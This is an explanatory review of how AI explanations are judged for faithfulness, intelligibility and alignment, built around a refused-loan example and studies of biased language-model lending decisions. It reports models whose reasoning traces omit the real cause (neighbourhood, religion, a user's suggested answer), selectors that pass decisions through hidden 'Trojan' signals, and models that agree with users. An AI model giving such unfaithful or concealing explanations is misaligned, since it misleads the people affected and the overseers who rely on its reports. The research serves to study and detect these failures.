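# Faithfulness, intelligibility and alignment of AI explanations

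## What an AI explanation can be checked against

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. This was fairly easy for some early systems. MYCIN, a 1970s research program that diagnosed blood infections, applied if-then rules that its programmers had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Most current systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so an explanation of what they did has to be produced separately. That explanation can itself be wrong, so the people who rely on it need some way to check it.

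Much of the recent research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it has a full answer. It can produce an explanation the same way. The explanation usually reads well, but that is only weak evidence that it is true.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model receives an application listing the applicant's income, debts, postcode and loan size, and refuses it. The model explains that the applicant earns too little for a loan of this size. But the postcode made the difference, since the model would have approved the loan for someone with the same finances and an address across town. Because the case is invented, we know the real cause with a certainty that nobody has about a real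 model.

But *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this. It gave four language models two versions of each of a set of real US mortgage applications, with identical finances. One version kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other substituted a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the first version more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the refusal rate was 54.7% for the first version and 34.0% for the second.

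The models had to choose their reasons from the nine codes that US lenders report, such as debt-to-income ratio, collateral and credit history. No code mentions the neighbourhood, so a model that turned someone down because of it could give no accurate reason except "other". One model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit information. These gaps may be larger or smaller at a real lender. All four models were small, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the missing credit data may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

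### Forms of explanation

A rationale is a part of the input that an explanation marks as the basis for the output, such as a highlighted income line in the loan application. Other explanations use importance scores, which rate how much each part of the input mattered to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes these scores as a list of numbers, one per input token. Some methods calculate each score by deleting or masking the token and measuring how much the model's output changes. Others fit a much simpler model that imitates the large one for inputs close to the one in question. Scores for single tokens don't capture the effects of combinations (an income of 24,000 is low only relative to a loan of 200,000), so some methods score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases.

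A self-explanation is an explanation that a language model writes of its own output, often after giving the answer. In Sun's notation, the model first produces an answer *y* from the input *x*, and then an explanation *z* from *x* and *y*. An explanation produced in this order cannot have influenced the answer, and nothing forces it to describe what did. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) also counts lists of important words and counterfactuals, such as "with an income of 40,000 the application would have succeeded", as self-explanations. A list of important words can look just like a set of importance scores, but the model wrote it as text and no one measured the words' importance.

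Models can also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get a trace from an ordinary chat model: show it a few examples with worked steps, or add the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, write a trace without such a prompt. The model produces a trace *r* from the input *x*, then produces the answer from *x* and *r* together, so the trace can influence the answer. But the input can also influence the answer directly. In the loan decision, the postcode can affect the outcome without appearing in the trace.

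Structured reasoning requires a model to reason in prescribed steps or in a formal language before or while it answers. Step-by-step prompting lets the model choose the steps. A bank that wanted more control could require the model to calculate the ratio of debt to income and compare it with a fixed limit before deciding. Alternatively, it could have the model translate the lending rules into logical formulas for a separate program to evaluate.

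The last form is an answer with citations. It usually goes with retrieval grounding, which means giving a model documents found by search and asking it to base its answer and explanation on them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a retriever finds the documents and a generator, typically a language model, drafts the answer from them, often with citations in the text. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), some systems cite as they write, while others look for sources after finishing the answer, which raises the risk that answer and source don't match. In the loan case, the retriever might fetch the bank's lending policy, and the refusal would cite the policy's paragraph on minimum income.

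### Three comparisons

An explanation can be compared with the model it is about, with what a reader understands from it, or with the reasons that people would accept. In the doctoral thesis *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rizzo calls the corresponding properties faithfulness, intelligibility and alignment. This division is not standard. Sun uses faithfulness, plausibility and utility, meaning whether the explanation helps a user achieve a goal. Checking which things a study compared is therefore safer than relying on the name it gives the result.

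Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what led the model to its output. The loan explanation is unfaithful because it cites income instead of the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need one. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because explanations lose information when they simplify. If low income had contributed a little to the refusal and the postcode a lot, the explanation would be partly faithful, and the bank would have to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

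There is less agreement on what the explanation should match. Jacovi and Goldberg say it should match the model's reasoning process. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) defines faithfulness by the model's behaviour, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks whether the explanation helps an observer predict that behaviour on related inputs. The difference would matter to the bank. If someone resubmitted the application with a new postcode and the model approved it, that would be evidence that the postcode affects the decision. But it would not show whether the model treats the postcode as a sign of local house prices or of the applicant's ethnicity, so an explanation could correctly cite the postcode but misstate its role. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the tests then in use looked only at outputs, and so measured whether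 a model's outputs were consistent with one another rather than whether its explanations were faithful.

Intelligibility, a term from research on human-computer interaction, is how well a given reader can understand an explanation and draw correct conclusions about the model from it. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, note that an explanation that helps a researcher modify a model may be no use to a teacher who wants to know right away why a student is struggling. A table of importance scores for every token in the loan application might suit the bank's engineers but confuse the applicant.

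A model might reject an applicant because of their address but give the explanation "Your income is too low." An applicant who believes this may find a better-paid job, apply again from the same address, and get the same refusal. The explanation is easy to understand but leads to a false conclusion about the model, and a study that only measures whether people find an explanation clear would miss this problem. Pinto and Paquette treat intelligibility and faithfulness as independent. That seems right if intelligibility only means understanding the explanation. If it also means drawing correct conclusions about the model, the two overlap, because a reader can hardly draw correct conclusions from a false account except by luck.

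Alignment is how closely the reasons in an explanation match a human standard, such as expert criteria. The loan explanation aligns well, because any loan officer would recognise low income relative to the loan as a reason. A faithful explanation would align less well, because it would cite the applicant's postcode, which no bank's criteria should include. *ExSum* (2022) makes the general point that when a model relies on a spurious cue, a correct explanation of it should have a low alignment score.

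The score also depends on the choice of standard. The standard could be a bank's written policy or an experienced underwriter's reasons for the same application, and these won't always agree. In the mortgage study, Agarwal and colleagues used the codes that the real lender had recorded when it refused the same application. They divided the number of codes the model and the lender shared by the number of different codes that either had used. If the lender cited debt and collateral and the model cited debt and credit history, the score would be one third. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, depending on the model, the state and the group. The models' reasons therefore mostly differed from the lenders', but the scores don't show whether the reasons the models gave were their real ones.

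### Two ambiguous words

"Faithful" has a second common meaning in research on retrieval grounding, where it often refers to source faithfulness, meaning how well the documents that a model received, or that its text cites, support the claims in the text. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) use the word this way in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They check explanations of programming questions against textbooks by measuring the share of clauses in an explanation that closely match a clause in the book. They make clear that they are concerned with external evidence, not the model's internal states. If the refusal letter quotes the bank's minimum-income rule accurately, it can be faithful to the policy even if the rule played no part in the model's decision.

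Some papers on citations combine the two meanings. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual technical name for retrieval grounding. A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because a model that already has the answer can write it down and then attach whichever passage fits, as *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes. Below, "faithfulness" on its own means faithfulness to the model.

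"Alignment" is even more confusing, because in AI it most often means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Alignment in this sense doesn't determine whether a system's explanations match expert criteria, and a system with harmful goals could still give explanations that match those criteria closely. Rizzo uses the word both for coherence between human and model reasoning and for coherence with human values. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) calls an explanation aligned when the model computes its prediction from the explanation itself, using a simple function. A loan model that adds up visible points for income and debt would come close to this. Checking for this kind of alignment means comparing the explanation with the model, so it belongs with faithfulness.

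### Why a model's reasons cannot simply be read off

Researchers cannot check an explanation simply by reading a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No single parameter corresponds to a rule like "refuse applicants from this postcode", and whatever the model has learned about postcodes is likely to be spread over many parameters that also serve other functions. With commercial models, outsiders often cannot inspect the parameters. Researchers can link some internal patterns to recognisable concepts, but Sun cautions that a match between an explanation and selected internal signals may capture only part of the computation. Without a definitive account of the computation to compare an explanation with, researchers have to use indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions.

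Asking the model does not solve this problem, because its reply is another output. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a loan task with 2,500 synthetic applications, in which they varied one sentence about the applicant's religion and kept the finances the same. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in its trace for the refusal, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in its trace for the approval. Neither trace gave religion as a reason, and only 12.4% of all the responses where the decision flipped did so.

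They use a perturbation test, which changes something in the input or the trace and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If income explained the refused loan, changing the postcode should make no difference. The test is better at showing that a factor matters across many applications than at explaining any one refusal. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance, and an effect as small as 3.7 points can be detected only over many cases.

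## Arguments that the three properties can come apart

The bank's letter about low income was intelligible and aligned but not faithful, because the postcode had decided the case. An explanation can have or lack each of the three properties, which gives eight combinations, and the table shows a version of the loan explanation for each. The table treats the properties as present or absent, although all three come in degrees. In the table, an explanation counts as intelligible if the applicant can understand its wording, and as aligned if its reason appears in the bank's written policy.

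| Faithful | Intelligible | Aligned | What decided the case | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Income | "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." |
| Yes | Yes | No | Postcode | "With the same finances and an address across town, you would have got the loan." |
| Yes | No | Yes | Income | Importance scores for all 900 tokens of the application, highest for income and loan size |
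| Yes | No | No | Postcode | Importance scores for all 900 tokens, highest for the postcode |
| No | Yes | Yes | Postcode | "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." |
| No | Yes | No | Postcode | "You applied on a Friday." |
| No | No | Yes | Postcode | "Back-end DTI exceeds the para. 4.2(b) cap net of compensating factors." |
| No | No | No | Postcode | Importance scores for all 900 tokens, highest for the commas |

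The letter about low income appears twice, once as a true explanation and once as a false one. An applicant who receives it cannot tell which it is.

Faithfulness and alignment are hard to combine, because a faithful explanation can match the bank's policy only if the model's actual reason does. The two rows that combine them therefore use a different model, which bases its decisions on income. A bank whose model relies on postcode can't get both properties by rewording the letter and has to change the model.

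The unfaithful letters count as intelligible only because the table uses a weak definition of intelligibility. Under the stricter definition, which requires the reader to draw correct conclusions about the model, an unfaithful letter can be intelligible only by luck. For example, the model might use the postcode as a sign of ethnicity, while the letter attributes the decision to falling house prices in the area. The letter gives the wrong reason, but an applicant who believes it will correctly expect a better result with an address across town.

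An explanation can be aligned but unintelligible only if it has two readers, such as an applicant who can't follow it and an underwriter who can. A technical explanation can easily be clear to one reader and not to another. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, give the example of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights describe the model completely, but a reader without the training may not understand them.

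A language model would probably not write the letter about Friday. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), developers optimise language models to give coherent and helpful responses, and the models also tend to agree with their users, so their self-explanations usually fit what people expect. An unfaithful self-explanation is therefore more likely to resemble the false letter about income, which is also the hardest to catch.

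Self-explanations can also depart from a model's reasoning in ways that help the reader. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, note that people's explanations often do the same. Someone may explain why 12 divided by 4 is 3 by describing a 12-slice pizza shared by four people, without having thought of pizza to get the answer. Three raters checked the responses of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to 200 instructions. At least two of them found an explanation in 137 responses, and an illustrative element such as an example in 86 of those. Such illustrations do no harm as long as readers recognise them as illustrations.

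### When a faithful rationale misleads

Even a faithful explanation can fail to meet that condition, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) concludes that faithfulness is not enough. Its case study is the select-predict model, which researchers designed to guarantee faithful rationales.

In a select-predict model, a selector *s* takes the input *x* and produces a mask that marks each word as kept or hidden, and a predictor *p* computes the output from the kept words alone. The whole model is *m*(*x*) = *p*(*s*(*x*) ⊙ *x*), where ⊙ means applying the mask to the input. In a loan model, the selector might keep the income and the loan size and hide everything else, including the postcode. Researchers accepted the kept words as a faithful rationale because the predictor provably received nothing else.

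But the selector still reads the whole application, so it can make the decision itself and pass it on in code. For instance, it could keep words near the start of the application for an approval and words near the end for a refusal, and the predictor would only have to detect where the words were. The code could also be the number of commas in the kept text. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its readers would not expect.

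Such a code can emerge without anyone designing it, because training rewards correct outputs regardless of how the two parts produce them. To look for signs of one, Jacovi and Goldberg trained separate classifiers to predict the outputs of three select-predict models. One classifier received only the mask, not the words. On film reviews, where chance was 50%, it was correct 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another. On a different dataset, its accuracy for one of the models was about chance (33.5% against 33.3%). Another classifier received only the length of the kept text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For one model, it was correct 58% of the time on the film reviews, compared with 51% when the same features came from the full text.

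The effects are modest, and as Jacovi and Goldberg say, they don't prove that the predictors used the signals. The position of the kept words could correlate with the output for other reasons, for example if annoyed reviewers tend to give their verdict first. But the design doesn't guarantee that the predictor relied on the words, which it was supposed to do.

In the other main failure, the dominant selector, the kept words look reasonable. An invented film review illustrates this: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the developers trained the selector to imitate the rationales people give, and that people avoid citing a country as a reason to dislike a film. The selector then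 classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but keeps "disappointed". The output would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

The trick works because the selector keeps "disappointed" only after predicting "negative", so the word is as good a signal to the predictor as "Iran" was. The same could happen with loans. Suppose a bank has refused 90% of applicants from one postcode and 60% of applicants with low incomes. If the selector keeps the income line only for applicants from that postcode, then 90% of the applications that reach the predictor with an income line were refused. The predictor learns to refuse when it receives an income line, and the rationale mentions only income.

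Jacovi and Goldberg did not show a trained model doing this, but the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning traces, which cited debt ratios and left out religion. A trace offers even less of a guarantee than a select-predict rationale, because the model still has access to the whole input when it writes the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace both failures to the way people read explanations. Explaining behaviour involves causal attribution, or identifying what led to what, and social attribution, or assigning an intention to whoever acted. People readily assign intentions, and participants in a 1944 experiment even described simple animated shapes as having feelings and aims. Someone who sees a highlighted sentence will likewise assume that the model used it for some purpose.

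A reader may naturally assume that a highlight is either a summary or evidence. A summary is selected before the model decides and contains everything that informed the decision, while evidence is selected afterwards to support it. A select-predict model cannot guarantee that either assumption is correct, because its selector may have made the decision in advance, on grounds other than the highlighted text.

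Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation method faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision process. They also call it human-aligned if the model and the method behave as people would expect, given the intention people attribute to them. Developers can't control what readers assume, so Jacovi and Goldberg want them to learn those assumptions first and then build the model to fit them.

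Their remedy, predict-select-verify, makes it correct to read the highlight as evidence for the decision. The predictor first makes its decision from the full text. The selector then looks for a highlight, and the predictor runs again on the highlight alone to verify that it gives the same output. Because the decision comes first, the selector can no longer influence it. Producing the explanation also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas select-predict models usually make more errors than models that use the full text, in one case nearly three times as many.

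However, the guarantee is narrow. In the film review, the predictor could predict "negative" because of "Iran" and predict "negative" again when given only "disappointed". The highlight "disappointed" would pass, and a reader who took it for the deciding factor would be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlight covers everything the predictor used. Their remedy therefore works only for readers who take a highlight as supporting evidence, and experiments would have to test whether most people do.

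Jacovi and Goldberg add a step that does better on this point. The user asks a contrastive question, such as why the model refused the loan rather than approving it, and highlights the part of the input that they think supports the other outcome. The predictor then runs on that part alone. If it agrees with the user, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original output. A loan applicant could highlight their finances, see the model approve them, and then learn that adding the postcode turns the approval into a refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg tried this on a real model that had classified a news story about faulty Siemens phones as technology instead of business. The model classified the body of the story alone as business, and adding the word "Siemens" from the headline changed the result back to technology.

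### Whether an explanation has to be plausible

A Trojan explanation looks odd to its readers, so one possible response is to require explanations to be plausible as well as faithful. Pinto and Paquette include this requirement in a hierarchy. Usefulness is at the top and needs both faithfulness and intelligibility above some minimum. Those two are independent of each other. Faithfulness requires stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, and intelligibility requires plausibility, which they define as agreement with human intuition.

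The stability requirement is sound for models that are themselves stable. If such a model's explanations treat the same debt ratio as decisive in one application and minor in a nearly identical one, they deserve suspicion. But Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that an overfitted model, which has learned accidental patterns in its training data, may decide similar cases on different grounds, and faithful explanations of it would then have to vary too. Unstable explanations are therefore evidence of unfaithfulness but don't prove it.

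The plausibility requirement is harder to defend. In Pinto and Paquette's hierarchy, an implausible explanation is not intelligible and therefore not useful. According to the honest letter, the applicant would have got the loan with an address across town. Most people would find that reason for refusing credit counterintuitive, so the letter would count as useless under the hierarchy, even though it is the one an applicant or a regulator would most want to see. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is a sign of a problem with the model, but nobody could notice the problem without first understanding the explanation.

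*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that readers may understand an explanation and still find it implausible at first, particularly when it challenges what they believed. The paper treats plausibility as helpful for comprehension but not required.

Pinto and Paquette's own test supports the same conclusion. It uses a neural network that detects students who game a tutoring program. Participants see which patterns of actions the network has learned to look for, then predict its output for new students. The questionnaire replaces each feature's name with a code such as v07, so participants can answer correctly without knowing what any feature means. Pinto and Paquette consider this design a weakness, because it makes plausibility impossible to assess and measures only surface understanding. The criticism is fair, but the design also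 means that people could predict the model's output correctly from an explanation they could not judge by intuition.

Part of the requirement remains. Readers who expect a financial reason may assume that the letter about the postcode contains a mistake, and ignore it. Plausibility would then often influence understanding, and researchers can measure that influence.

Jacovi and Goldberg object on other grounds to plausibility, by which they mean how convincing an explanation is. People explain things for many purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading, but someone who asks for an explanation of an AI decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right. Building a model to be plausible therefore serves a different goal from the user's. When the model is wrong, a plausible explanation can turn a mistake into something like a lie. They conclude that pursuing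 plausibility is an ethical issue, and that users, once they understand the model's steps, should judge for themselves whether those steps make sense.

The film review shows how this could happen in practice, because training on human rationales rewarded the selector for hiding "Iran". A bank that trained its model to give the reasons underwriters give would run the same risk.

Part of this dispute comes from the two sides using "plausibility" differently. Pinto and Paquette use it to mean that an explanation fits people's intuition, and they don't tell anyone to train models for it. Jacovi and Goldberg object to making persuasion a goal. A developer can accept both that plausible explanations are easier to follow and that plausibility is a bad training target. But a framework that makes plausibility a prerequisite for usefulness gives developers a motive to aim for it.

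Much of the field still keeps plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a goal and reports that most authors count it as part of interpretability. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which introduces a scoring guide for explanations, includes it so that evaluators can mark down a justification based on implausible evidence, but notes that Jacovi and Goldberg's work suggests this could encourage deception. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social science that Jacovi and Goldberg draw on, suggests that if the goal is trust, a simple explanation that people understand and accept may do more good than a more probable one. This is an argument for keeping plausibility, but it assumes that the model deserves the trust.

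Kunz and Kuhlmann connect the disagreement to a split between research communities. Language processing researchers mostly want explanations to show how a model reached its output, so they distrust human-like explanations, while human-computer interaction researchers tend to prefer them because users understand them naturally.

Some definitions of plausibility add to the confusion by combining different properties. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats plausibility as persuasiveness and understandability together, and Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls an explanation plausible if it is understandable, intuitive and convincing. The letter about the postcode is easy to understand but unconvincing as a reason, so it has no clear score on a scale that combines the two.

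### Four meanings of alignment

"Alignment" has a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned when it does what readers take it to be doing. Readers will take a letter to name the deciding factor, so the honest letter about the postcode is aligned in this sense and the false letter about income is not. This kind of alignment is close to intelligibility in the demanding sense, because it depends on readers drawing the right conclusions.

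It differs slightly from simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on other inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a simulatability test may miss a dominant selector. If most people in the postcode have low incomes, an observer who believes the letter about income will still predict most refusals there.

Many papers use "plausibility" to mean agreement with human rationales. They ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then measure how much the model's highlights overlap with those words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives the example of a hate speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the text that supported their decisions. The overlap score doesn't measure whether readers find an explanation convincing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against using it to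 judge faithfulness. People's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so matching it provides no information about how the model works.

The comparison also depends on whose rationale it uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that annotators with different backgrounds may label the same message differently and give different reasons, all of them valid. A score based on a single reference rationale would penalise a model for giving another annotator's valid reasons.

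A third standard is expert criteria, such as a bank's lending policy or, as in the T-FIX benchmark, the considerations that specialists list for a task. Experts and lay people can disagree sharply about the same text. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Still, the false letter about income would probably score higher than the honest one against both human rationales and expert criteria.

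Finally, alignment can mean fit with users' goals or values, as it does in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's medical example, a patient gets reasons in plain language, while a doctor gets the diagnostic pathway and a record to check if there is a dispute. The same text can then be aligned for one person and misaligned for another. The honest loan letter would help an applicant who wanted to complain, but the bank might not want to send it.

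Below, "alignment" covers agreement with human rationales and with expert criteria, and the standard each study uses needs to be stated. How well an explanation fits readers' assumptions is treated as part of intelligibility, and how well it fits users' goals as part of usefulness, which depends on the other properties and on what the user is trying to do.

### Other ways to divide the ground

Herrera distinguishes four dimensions: faithfulness, plausibility, truthfulness and contrastivity. Truthfulness is agreement with external facts or with a source text, and it differs from faithfulness. Suppose the loan model misreads an income of 24,000 as 2,400 and refuses the loan on that basis. The explanation "Your income is only 2,400" is then faithful but false. Contrastivity is how well an explanation shows why the model gave this output instead of another. The dimensions overlap somewhat, since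 Herrera also counts agreement with the source text as faithfulness in tasks such as summarisation.

His worked example is a refused loan. The system uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. SHAP assigns −0.35 to the credit score of 580, −0.25 to the income of $25,000, −0.15 to the existing debt and +0.10 to the length of employment. The system's message to the applicant mentions the score, income and employment but not the debt. It also states that the score is below the minimum usually associated with approved applications. The system later estimates that an income of about $43,000 would probably change the decision.

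Under Meske and colleagues' rule, leaving out computational steps or secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but no less faithful, provided that what remains is true. Giving reasons that the underlying model doesn't support is misrepresentation, even if the explanation reads well. By this rule, leaving out the debt is probably acceptable. Including the usual minimum score and the figure of $43,000 is not acceptable unless someone has checked them, because neither follows from the four SHAP values. The bank could check the income figure by running the model again with the higher income.

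The framework of Meske and colleagues has five criteria, each checked against something different: plausibility (the user), fidelity (the model or the sources), truthfulness (external facts), domain validity (professional knowledge) and actionability (the decision to be made). The word "fidelity" again covers two properties, faithfulness when the explanation accompanies a decision model and source faithfulness when it stands alone. The framework draws partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts in Germany. None of the nursing staff wanted to know how an algorithm worked, but they were a small group with practical worries about care and paperwork, and people contesting a decision about themselves might well answer differently.

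Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' TAXAL framework sorts explanations by how people understand them (cognitive), how people use them (functional) and how well they reflect the model's behaviour (causal). They map plausibility to the cognitive dimension, faithfulness to the causal one and truthfulness to the functional one. The last pairing is odd, since a true explanation can be useless. They also rate common techniques, giving step-by-step prompting "high" for the cognitive and functional dimensions and "medium" for the causal one, although another of their tables describes its causal tracing as weak. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

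| Framework | Compared with the model | Compared with the reader | Compared with facts or expert knowledge | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Paquette | Faithfulness | Intelligibility, plausibility | None | Stability, usefulness |
| Herrera | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Truthfulness | Contrastivity |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (TAXAL) | Causal dimension | Cognitive dimension | Truthfulness, as part of the functional dimension | Functional dimension |
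| Meske and colleagues | Fidelity | Plausibility | Truthfulness, domain validity | Actionability |

All four include a comparison with the model and one with the reader, but only Meske and colleagues list agreement with expert knowledge separately. In the other three, an explanation that cites the postcode could score the same as one that cites income, as long as each was true of its model and the reader found it reasonable.

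Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to actionability, which they define as how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and potentially highly actionable, but questionably faithful. Yet they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it.

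These positions are compatible if self-explanations are used for something other than showing how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using them to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language, or as arguments for a person to weigh. A model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check each point against the patient's records. It then matters little whether the list reflects how the model works. But the refused applicant needs to know what the model will do next time, and checking their own payslips won't reveal that the postcode made the difference. An explanation can therefore be actionable without being faithful if the action relies on facts the user can check, but not if it relies on the model's future behaviour.

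This opinion paper reports no experiments. For explanations that support human decisions, it proposes comparing people who receive self-explanations with people who receive none or only basic ones, and measuring their accuracy, their workload and how often they wrongly override the model.

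## Experiments that test faithfulness to the model

Most tests of faithfulness are perturbation tests, and what they change depends on the form of the explanation. To test a rationale, researchers delete words from the input. To test a reasoning trace or a self-explanation, they can also add a hint to the question, change the facts stated in the question, or edit the trace.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

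Two common measures for rationales come from a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them as follows. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its original output on the full input *x*, and let *R* be the rationale. Then:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

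comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* deleted)

Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because the model is then about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed.

Suppose the loan model gives a refusal a probability of 0.90, and two explanation methods produce different rationales for it.

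| Rationale | Refusal probability, rationale alone | Refusal probability, rationale deleted | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

B scores better on sufficiency and A scores better on comprehensiveness, and both scores are correct. B might be a sentence in which the applicant admits that their debts exceed their income, in an application that also lists both figures. The sentence is almost enough on its own for the model to refuse the application, but deleting it changes little because the model still has the figures. A might be the postcode, which appears only once, so deleting it removes information that the model can't get from the rest of the application.

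Explanation infidelity tests importance scores by treating them as predictions. If income has an importance of 0.3, removing it should lower the model's output by 0.3. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each favour a different explanation of the same output. Their invented model has four inputs and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. An explanation that lists exactly those numbers has zero infidelity. But its top two inputs alone produce an output of only 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, which is very poor.

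The bottom two inputs look unimportant, since removing either one lowers the model's output by 2 or less. Removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely replace the other. Comprehensiveness therefore favours an explanation that ranks those two highest, while sufficiency favours one that ranks the middle two highest.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues write such measures in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. For an explanation *e*:

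Faith(*e*) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs the test compares with the original, ℓ assesses how well the model's response to each one fits the explanation, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing measures this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows four of these measures.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
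|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | How far the model's score falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How little the score falls | Mean |
| Infidelity | Many perturbed inputs | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of inputs replaced by baseline values | The fall in the score, paired with the summed importance of the replaced inputs | Correlation |

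In their view, the measures differ because a rationale can be read as different claims. Highlighting the postcode could mean that the refusal depends on the postcode, or that the postcode alone is enough for a refusal, and one can be true while the other is false. More precise measurement won't settle which claim to test, so whoever runs the test has to choose one and justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. For notices to refused borrowers, for example, they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified.

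This is convincing for the measures they cover, and it weakens the case for calling a method "more faithful" because it wins on one metric. Their argument that these measures share a single concept of faithfulness is weaker. The functional admits only measures that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so the agreement on what counts as evidence is partly built in. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a different concept, which the functional does not cover.

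### Hints that the trace leaves out

A self-explanation usually makes its claim in words, which removes some of this ambiguity, but it can mislead by leaving something out. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested for such omissions by adding a biasing feature to a question, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always A. A trace counted as unfaithful if the feature changed the model's answer and the trace didn't mention it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank) illustrates the test with a question about 3!, the product 1 × 2 × 3. Without a hint, the model works out that the answer is 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and picks that option, as if it had calculated the answer.

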